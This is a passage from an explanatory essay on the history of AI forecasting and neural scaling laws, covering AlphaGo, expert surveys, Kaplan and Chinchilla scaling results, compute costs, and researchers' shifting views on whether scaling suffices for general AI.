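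In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a better method, Monte Carlo tree search. His program, Crazy Stone, played out many random games from the possible moves and concentrated on the moves that won most often. It beat professionals in 2013 and 2014, both times with a four-stone head start. After the second win, Coulom said a machine would win without a head start in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. Other programmers agreed that computers would eventually win, but many Go players were not so sure. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) were hopeful that methods based on randomness would finally master the game.

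In October 2015, nineteen months after Coulom's guess, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Silver (2016) and his colleagues announced the result in *Nature* the following January and noted that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, who told reporters he was confident of winning "at least this time", according to AFP's *Game over?* (2016). AlphaGo won four of their five games in March 2016, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

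| Forecast | Made in | Date it implied | Compared with 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred years, maybe longer (*Times*) | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 80 years too late |
| About ten years (Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue) | 2007 | 2017 | One or two years too late |
| Maybe ten years (Coulom) | 2014 | 2024 | Eight or nine years too late |

Hsu came closest on the date, but he expected the win to come from chess-style search and said that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role, whereas AlphaGo used Monte Carlo search. Coulom understood much better how a program might win, but ranking the forecasts by date alone would put him well behind Hsu.

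Coulom's guess was reasonable given what he had seen. Programs had improved little in the previous year, and more hardware did not seem to help much. Some entrants at the 2014 tournament ran on supercomputers with 2,048 processor cores, but both finalists used 64-core machines. Strong players said they often just knew which moves deserved attention and could not explain how, so programmers could not write this knowledge as rules.

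AlphaGo learned these judgements from examples. One neural network picked out promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a version of Monte Carlo search combined the two. The networks were convolutional, like AlexNet, and treated the board much like a picture. The missing idea came largely from image recognition, and someone following computer Go tournaments might not have looked there.

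Compute contributed to AlphaGo's win mostly through training, before the games began. generationux's *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, lists 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors for the largest version. A smaller version, on one machine with eight graphics processors, won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and the large version beat it about 77% of the time. So most of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals did not depend on the extra machines. But DeepMind had spent weeks training the networks on dozens of graphics processors, and neither version would have played so well without that training.

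One missed forecast shows that specialists can be wrong about the waiting time by a factor of five or more when a method arrives from a neighbouring field, but not that they are usually too cautious.

### What official reports and a poll said in 2016

After AlphaGo, official bodies still did not think general AI was near. In September 2016 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reviews the field every few years, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel expected AI to change transport, health care and other parts of city life. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and it thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely to be developed in the near future.

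A month later the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* endorsed what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The phrase was cautious enough to fit forecasts of both 2040 and 2140.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure opinion more directly by polling the Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured. He published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. He quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked the Fellows when they thought it would be achieved. Of 193 Fellows, 80 replied.

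| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows who responded considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that experts did not regard it as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. A Fellow could expect it in 2050 and still be very worried about it.

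The poll also had a wide top category, like the 1972 survey, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Superintelligence is a higher bar than general AI, so the answers are weak evidence of when the Fellows expected machines to match people. The poll did not mention scaling. Still, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee, none of 80 senior researchers expected superintelligence within ten years.

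### Narrow skill, data and cost

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) asked whether deep learning was near the end of its progress, since it depended on a training method from 1986. In one of the article's examples, a program correctly captioned a picture of doughnuts piled on a table, but captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Changing a single pixel could fool an image-recognition network. According to the article, a deep-learning system might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old might need only one.

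The 40 million is an exaggeration, but the roughly 1,200 pictures per category in ImageNet's contest are still far more than a child needs. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT, who studied how machines might learn from fewer examples, thought the problem would take "many, many generations". Hinton himself complained that most conference papers made minor variations on existing methods instead of examining what was deficient in those methods.

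Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published the fullest critique in January 2018. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten concerns, including the need for huge amounts of data, poor performance when conditions changed and difficulty telling causes from correlations. Marcus argued that researchers should keep deep learning but would have to supplement it with other techniques, such as programs that manipulate symbols, to reach general AI. He therefore accepted the first claim and rejected the third. Many of his examples were good, but they described the systems of the time, and a larger network may not share a smaller one's weaknesses.

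By December 2019 people inside the leading laboratories were voicing similar doubts. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* reprints several remarks from *Wired*'s coverage of that month's main machine-learning conference. The site argues that only a mind can create a mind, so it has reason to welcome such doubts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compared the field to a dog that had caught the car it was chasing. Facebook's director of AI, whose company could easily afford to build bigger systems, had recently warned that companies should not expect to keep making progress just by doing so with more compute and data. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways they already had.

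Bengio complained that AI systems were narrow, pointing out that one with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other. DeepMind's algorithms had learned dozens of Atari games from raw pixels (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

The following month BBC's *Researchers*, an article about whether an AI winter was coming, quoted Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University describing "a general feeling of plateau". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook accepted that more data and compute had produced impressive advances, but thought this approach would not suit every problem and that systems had to learn more from less data. Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind, by contrast, expected the next decade to bring more general systems, partly through methods that had already worked. The article is weak evidence of how common the pessimism was,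 since the reporter had set out to ask about a winter.

An analysis by the AI company OpenAI, cited by IEEE Spectrum, supported the worry about cost. It found that the compute used to train the largest systems had doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. The faster rate multiplies compute by about 11.5 a year. Even if the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of training grows about eightfold each year, so the successor to a $10,000 training run would cost about $350 million five years later. Spending growth therefore had to slow at some point, but the calculation can't be used to predict what the systems will be able to do by then.

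The objections about data and narrowness had more to do with how researchers trained their networks. Most systems learned one task from examples of that task, so they could do little else. R-CNN had partly got around this in 2014. Its network first learned from a million ImageNet pictures and then needed far fewer labelled boxes to learn detection. If a network could learn something general from plentiful material, each new task might need only a little data of its own. The sceptics of 2019 had good evidence against training a separate network for every task, but much less against training one very large network on material that covered many tasks.

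## What did the scaling experiments of 2017 to 2022 show?

Web text is material of this kind, because it contains translations, sums, recipes, exam questions and arguments. A language model is a network that predicts how text continues. The right answer is whatever comes next in the document, so nobody has to label anything. Four studies published between 2017 and 2022 measured how language models and some other networks improve with scale. They are the best historical test of the second claim, that performance improves predictably.

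### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), who worked for the Chinese internet company Baidu, brought back learning curves, which benchmark tables had largely replaced. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they studied translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification.

For each task, the researchers took subsets of a large training set, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds of times bigger than the smallest. For every subset, they searched for the network size that gave the fewest errors on a separate set of examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-processor time in total.

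The errors followed a power law:

error = a × m^−b

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b is the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured exponents.

| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times as much |
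| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 19% | 1,600 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |

The improvement was regular but much slower than most earlier theory had predicted, especially for language; the theory had given exponents of 0.5 or 1. Better network designs reduced the error by a constant proportion and left the exponent almost unchanged. Two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. If this holds generally, researchers can compare designs on a small dataset and expect the same ranking on a large one. A better design would also help as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the dataset.

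The power law holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, the error must level off above zero, for instance because some examples are mislabelled, but the team never reached that point on a real task.

On the largest subsets, errors were often higher than the law predicted. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poorly chosen training settings, and better settings usually closed much of the gap. Adjusting the settings is sensible engineering, but it makes the law harder to refute, because a researcher can always blame a bad result on the settings. Other researchers still found the pattern convincing. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which studied data and model size together, describes it as "strikingly consistent".

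### Kaplan's law for model size

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which reported similar laws for language models over a much wider range. They trained transformers, a network design from 2017, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

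Their law for model size is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

- L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values, and a perfect predictor would score 0.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary and the positions of words.
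- N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters. It depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
- α is the exponent, about 0.076.

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of 16%. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. For that increase, the law predicts a 30% cut in loss, from about 2.30 to 1.60. At a loss of 2.30, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 10%, and at 1.60, about 20%.

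The law holds only for transformers that have enough data and are trained until the loss has almost stopped falling. If data or compute is short, extra parameters help less. Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for these two cases, with exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute exponent means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, if the developer divides it well between a larger model and more training.

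The shape of the network mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model. The type of network did matter. An older design called the LSTM matched transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later in the passage.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formula had to fail eventually, because it lets the loss fall towards zero as models grow, and nobody can predict real text perfectly. They also admitted they had no solid theory of why the laws held, and called the effects of model size and compute "especially mysterious". Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

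### GPT-3 as a test of the law

Kaplan's largest model was about the size of GPT-2, so GPT-3 tested the law far beyond the original data. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The loss kept following the power law in compute for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations.

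This was strong evidence for the second claim, although it did not confirm the 30% figure. By Kaplan's rule of thumb, a model as large as GPT-3 needs about a trillion tokens to avoid being limited by data, and GPT-3 was trained on less than a third of that.

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their laws would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. In January they described this point as "many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May, used about a third of that compute.

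Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a larger model could do new tasks without further training. The usual method was fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. With GPT-3 they instead used few-shot learning, in which they put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the text the model was to continue, without changing its parameters. GPT-2 had done badly at similar tests without fine-tuning, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 reached 29.9%.

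The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with the best earlier results, most of which came from models fine-tuned for the task.

| Test | GPT-3 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Eight mixed language tasks (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
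| Secondary-school English exams (RACE-h) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

Guessing scores 50 on the last test, and GPT-3 did no better however the team worded the question, so it had learned nothing useful for that test. A bug had also left some test material in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team's checks suggested that the leftover material affected few of the results.

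### What the loss leaves out

A falling loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but the law can't be used to predict which abilities will appear or when. Kaplan and colleagues had warned about this in their paper. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

The gap can be large, as in arithmetic. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 study, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% of three-digit subtractions right, while GPT-3 got 94.2% right. Yet the law for model size predicts that loss falls by only about 18% between the two. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training data found only 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Scores on other tasks, such as unscrambling words, mostly rose smoothly with model size. None of the models could reverse the letters of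 a word.

Part of the jump in arithmetic may come from the scoring, which counted only completely correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. When p rises from 0.45 to 0.93, the score rises from 9% to 80%, although accuracy per digit has only about doubled. Someone who knew p for a series of smaller models could perhaps have predicted the jump. The loss alone would not have been enough, because arithmetic makes up a tiny part of web text and hardly affects the average loss.

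### How people read the same results

The SuperGLUE score shows why the GPT-3 paper divided its readers. BERT-Large, a 2018 model with roughly 300 million parameters, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning. GPT-3 was more than 500 times larger but scored less than three points higher, a small gain for the increase in size. However, BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 examples of these tasks, whereas GPT-3 was shown only 32 examples of each and was not trained on them.

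Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people had scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for modest gains. He said the title of one response, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", summed up the consensus. He had treated the paper as the decisive test of scaling, and thought scaling had passed because the curves had not bent. By his account, samples of GPT-3's writing impressed many people over the following months, the paper won an award, and researchers began to claim that the result had been obvious. He was arguing for the side that had done well, so his memory is weak evidence of how common the disappointment was.

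Accounts written closer to the time are more favourable. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, says participants found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also describes GPT-3's behaviour as surprising, but notes that specially trained models still beat it on some tests.

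Readers who were disappointed by GPT-3 mostly compared its scores with those of the best systems of 2020, which was the right comparison for anyone who needed a working system that year. Branwen looked at how fast the scores and the loss were improving, which is more useful for forecasting, provided the improvement continues.

A dispute over LAMBADA, the last-word test, shows how easy it was to misjudge the rate of improvement. Under Kaplan's law, doubling a model's size cuts its loss by only 5%, so a believer in scaling should have expected a small gain from each doubling. Earlier in 2020, another group of researchers had noticed that doubling the size of a leading model improved its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 was ten times as large as the bigger of those two models and beat it by eight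 points, even without worked examples.

GPT-3's developers did not conclude that scale was enough for general AI. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", which means training a model only to predict text, "is likely to hit limits". They noted that this training gives every token the same weight, regardless of its importance, and that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, human feedback, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their paper therefore strongly supported the second claim but expressed doubts about the third.

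### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. For a transformer, the compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any increase should go into size, and OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3. Other companies then built still larger models and trained them on about the same amount of text.

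Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. In one, they fixed the compute, varied the size of the model and looked for the lowest loss. All three methods showed that size and data should grow roughly equally.

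| If compute grows tenfold | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan's team set the size of training steps. Steps normally start large and shrink towards the end of training, but the team used the same schedule for every run, whatever the amount of data. The loss measured partway through a long run is higher than it would have been in a shorter run whose steps had already shrunk. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and Hoffmann and colleagues think it contributed to the wrong balance between model size and data. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

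DeepMind then tested the new rule on a full-sized model, Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The compute figures below come from the formula above.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
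| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took much less compute to run.

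The comparison was imperfect because the team had also slightly changed the training procedure and the way it split text into tokens. The team had only these two comparable runs at full size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate part of the work, cites later research that also found it best to increase parameters and training tokens at roughly the same rate, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. So 20 tokens per parameter is a useful rule for one kind of text, not a universal ratio.

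Hoffmann and colleagues also replaced Kaplan's formula with one that allows for the unpredictability of language:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, while A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so increasing only one eventually stops helping. This may also explain the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own laws. Their compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than was possible with the amount of data they recommended. They wondered whether a model at that point would have extracted everything reliable from text, but in hindsight the contradiction probably arose because they had recommended too little data.

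The second claim still held after this correction, but in a more limited form. Kaplan's laws correctly predicted that larger models would keep improving, but they also led companies to build models several times too large for their budgets.

The new rule also made data a more serious constraint. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, around 70 times as many as GPT-3 used, and one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion.

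### The cost ceiling

The other obvious constraint was money. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and some readers inferred that cost would end the trend by about 2025.

Their arithmetic was right. Suppose the largest run of 2020 cost $10 million and the price of computation halves every two years. The table's middle column continues the 2018 trend, and its last column uses Epoch's figure for affordable compute from the 2026 check of Cotra's forecast.

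| Year | Cost if compute grows 11.5 times a year | Cost if compute grows 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2022 | $660 million | $65 million |
| 2025 | $350 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2026 | $2.9 trillion | $2.7 billion |

The 3.4-month doubling in training compute stopped well before 2025, when continuing it would have meant spending an implausible $350 billion on a single training run. MT-NLG, the largest run in the table above, used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues listed it 22 months after the GPT-3 paper, and at the old rate compute would have grown nearly 90-fold in that time.

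But the growth slowed instead of ending. At 3.6 times a year, compute still doubles about every six and a half months, and the cost of the largest run grows about two and a half times a year. In 2022, Branwen expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary expense within two years, though he listed a shortage of investment as something that could still stop scaling. The dollar amounts in the last column are only illustrative, since they depend on the assumed starting cost and on how fast prices fall, but they show why a slower trend could continue past 2025 when the original one could not.

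The cost argument also left out better algorithms. Raw compute grew much more slowly than the 11.5 times a year that *AI and Compute* had found in 2018. But effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, grew 10.7 times a year on Epoch's figures. Developers who used those algorithms therefore gained almost as much each year as the 2018 trend would have given them with unchanged methods.

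## Who changed their minds after 2020, and who still doubts scaling?

By 2022 there was good evidence that the performance of neural networks improves predictably with scale, so the argument moved on to whether scaling is enough for general AI. In 2023 several well-known researchers announced that they now expected human-level machines much sooner than before. This didn't always mean they thought scaling was enough, since someone can expect general AI soon and still think it needs a new idea.

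### People who changed their minds

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Yudkowsky on a podcast that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that it might be thousands of years away. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". Aaronson called this a mistake in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023). He had changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do, and then joined OpenAI. He accepts that scaling neural networks worked far better than he expected. But he says nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and he doesn't know whether progress will level off.

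He had thought of "thousands of years" as an admission of ignorance. But he writes that he demanded evidence from people who predicted a dramatic change and not from people who predicted that things would stay the same. If he had really been uncertain about the order of magnitude, he would have given an early arrival a fair chance. Someone who spreads their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 years gives a one-in-three chance of arrival within a century and about a 10% chance within 20 years.

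Other researchers replied below the essay. Ernie Davis wrote that he had not foreseen the boom, whether in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin said that in 2010 the theory of machine learning seemed to rule out such progress in the foreseeable future. He said he and his colleagues had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Norvig still found some of Kurzweil's reasoning weak, but trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own because they had been more accurate.

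Branwen changed his mind more gradually. When AlexNet won in 2012, he wondered whether it was an isolated success. Over the next few years he noticed datasets and models growing, researchers moving from one graphics card to eight, and convolutional networks spreading to one task after another. GPT-3 convinced him. Of the six people compared here, he comes closest to accepting all three claims.

Hinton had believed in neural networks for decades, but in 2023 he stopped thinking that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. This made him suspect that backpropagation learns better than the brain does. Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few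 years or decades. He still thought the models lacked a deliberate kind of reasoning.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had more to give up. In 2022 he published nonsensical questions that GPT-3 had answered with confident nonsense, and took this as a sign that it understood nothing. A year later he said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had long argued that thought depends on loops, and had not expected a network that passes signals in only one direction to write so well. (A language model does have a loop of sorts, since it reads each word it has written before choosing the next.)

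In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, the writer Alexey Guzey describes changing his mind and then changing it back. In 2017 he thought general AI would need ideas from neuroscience and would take decades. In August 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E astonished him, and that November he cried when he first used an early version of GPT-4, because he felt it was about to replace him. He was then sure that GPT-5 would be general AI. By August 2023 he had largely lost this belief, partly because he could not get ChatGPT to follow simple instructions, such as to keep trying after it failed. A year later he doubted that "AGI" was a coherent idea.

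| Person | Earlier view | What changed it | When | View of scaling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Perhaps thousands of years away | Language models | During the pandemic | Worked better than expected; may level off |
| Branwen | Needs deep new algorithms | Many results, then GPT-3 | 2012 to 2020 | Largely enough |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | GPT-4 and similar models | 2023 | Present methods may already learn better than brains |
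| Bengio | Decades or centuries | Recent language models | 2023 | Not enough yet, but the gap may close soon |
| Hofstadter | Very far off | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 2023 | No clear position |
| Guzey | Decades | DALL-E and GPT-4, then daily use | 2022, and back in 2023 | Accepted, then rejected |

### What such accounts cannot show

People revise their memories to fit what happened later. In 2024 Branwen recalled that Legg had predicted human-like agents for around 2025 and general AI by 2030. But in his 2011 post Legg had named 2025 as the most likely year for general AI. The difference is small, but Branwen's version made Legg look more accurate in 2024, when general AI within a year looked unlikely.

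Predictions written down at the time are better evidence. In December 2022 Guzey predicted that he would use GPT-4 for at least half an hour a day, but by mid-2024 he didn't use it at all on a typical day. Even this is hard to interpret, because he had relied on it heavily while programming every day and had since stopped programming. He also gives reasons to distrust his later scepticism. He had done little technical research, and OpenAI had ended his informal stay there, so he may have been talking himself out of a field he could not get into.

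People who change their minds also have more reason to write about it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers change their minds and 30 of them publish an account, while only 9 of the other 900 explain why they didn't. The 10% who changed their minds then write 77% of the accounts. Finding out how common a view is therefore requires asking people who would not otherwise have written about it.

### Two surveys about scaling

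For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about scaling. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, they analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion. Americans were overrepresented, 73% worked in universities, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter.

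Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents whether, given the compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed. When asked to guess how many would agree, respondents said 47% on average, the largest error in the survey. They guessed in bands of 20 percentage points, but this does not explain the gap, because a respondent who knew the right answer would have chosen the lowest band, which counted as 10%.

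| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should make more use of insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |

Researchers thought scaling had far more support among their colleagues than it did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of recent large models did not reflect what the field believed. If so, it is risky to infer expert opinion from what experts publish, even when hundreds of them do.

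The statement was about language only, so someone who rejected it would presumably reject the third claim too. But it was easy to reject because it said "any", so one exception was enough. And 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards general AI, so at least about 40% must have thought that scaling helped significantly but would not be enough. About half also expected some important problems to require explicit linguistic structure, such as word senses or grammatical relations. 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak by 2032.

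The second survey was part of a report on the future of AI research that AAAI (2025) published in March. The report's panel of 24 researchers included Brooks, Etzioni, Horvitz and Selman. The panel surveyed the wider AAAI community and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and about 20% from students. In the chapter on general AI, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

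Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 260 people (a little over 55%) answered the questions on reasoning, and about 150 (31%) answered those on robots and other systems with bodies. The 76% is therefore probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, and those who chose the topic may have had stronger views than the rest. AAAI also has many members who work on logic and planning. Of those who answered a question about human-level reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and facts.

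The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the finding as a judgment on language models, but the question covered all current approaches. According to the article, the panel's reasons for doubt include weak long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a structured memory for events.

The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so they can't show whether opinion changed between 2022 and 2025. But both suggest that most researchers outside a few leading companies had not accepted the third claim.

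### Why experts disagree

In 2019 and early 2020, before GPT-3, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what deep learning could not do. Fifteen worked in computer science, including machine learning, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. Cremer, who published the study in 2021, wanted to collect arguments rather than count opinions. All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful, but between them they named 40 limitations.

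Cremer then found five issues that both optimists and pessimists used to support their side: whether networks form abstract concepts, how well they generalise, whether they can build models of cause and effect, whether planning will emerge from training in complex environments, and whether a system has to act in the world to learn about it. Optimists thought new skills might appear as networks grew, while pessimists thought each new skill would take a disproportionate amount of extra data, so scaling would be too inefficient even if it worked in principle.

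Some of the pessimistic answers now look wrong. One expert had a hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", because it worked only on well-defined tasks with a lot of labelled data. Within about a year, GPT-3 had learned to translate and answer questions from unlabelled text. An optimist thought present techniques would work with as much compute as evolution had used, but that claim can't be tested because nobody can afford that much compute.

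Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and philosophy, such as how technologies usually develop and how far ahead anyone can usefully predict. They cite Hinton's remark that his fears come partly from being "mildly depressed", but he was explaining why he thought AI was dangerous, not why he thought it was close. Their argument fits long-range forecasts well, but several of Cremer's five questions are technical, and researchers have since made progress on them through experiments.

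### The continuing doubters

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text model would learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never know it. GPT-4, released the following year, correctly answered a question about it. LeCun had underestimated how much a network can work out about the physical world from text that does not state it directly.

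His general argument does not depend on this example. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of information from the eyes at about two megabytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that human-level AI will have to learn from video and other sensory data, using a different design that predicts what will happen in the world. The comparison is suggestive, but most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are born blind still learn to think. LeCun is not especially pessimistic about dates, and by early 2025 he too was talking about human-level AI in "several years". That January he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system. In 2026 they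 still have that role, and he has until about 2030 to be right.

In early 2025, Marcus defended his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He argued that adding data and compute to language models would not produce general AI, and said that the models still made up facts and reasoned badly. He also argued that scaling laws are generalisations from experiments, not laws of physics, and Kaplan and colleagues had said much the same about their own formulas. He conceded that there had been one more huge advance since his essay, and that he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's research assistant would work. His most testable claim is a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that by the end of 2027 AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks, such as following the plot of a film it has not seen.

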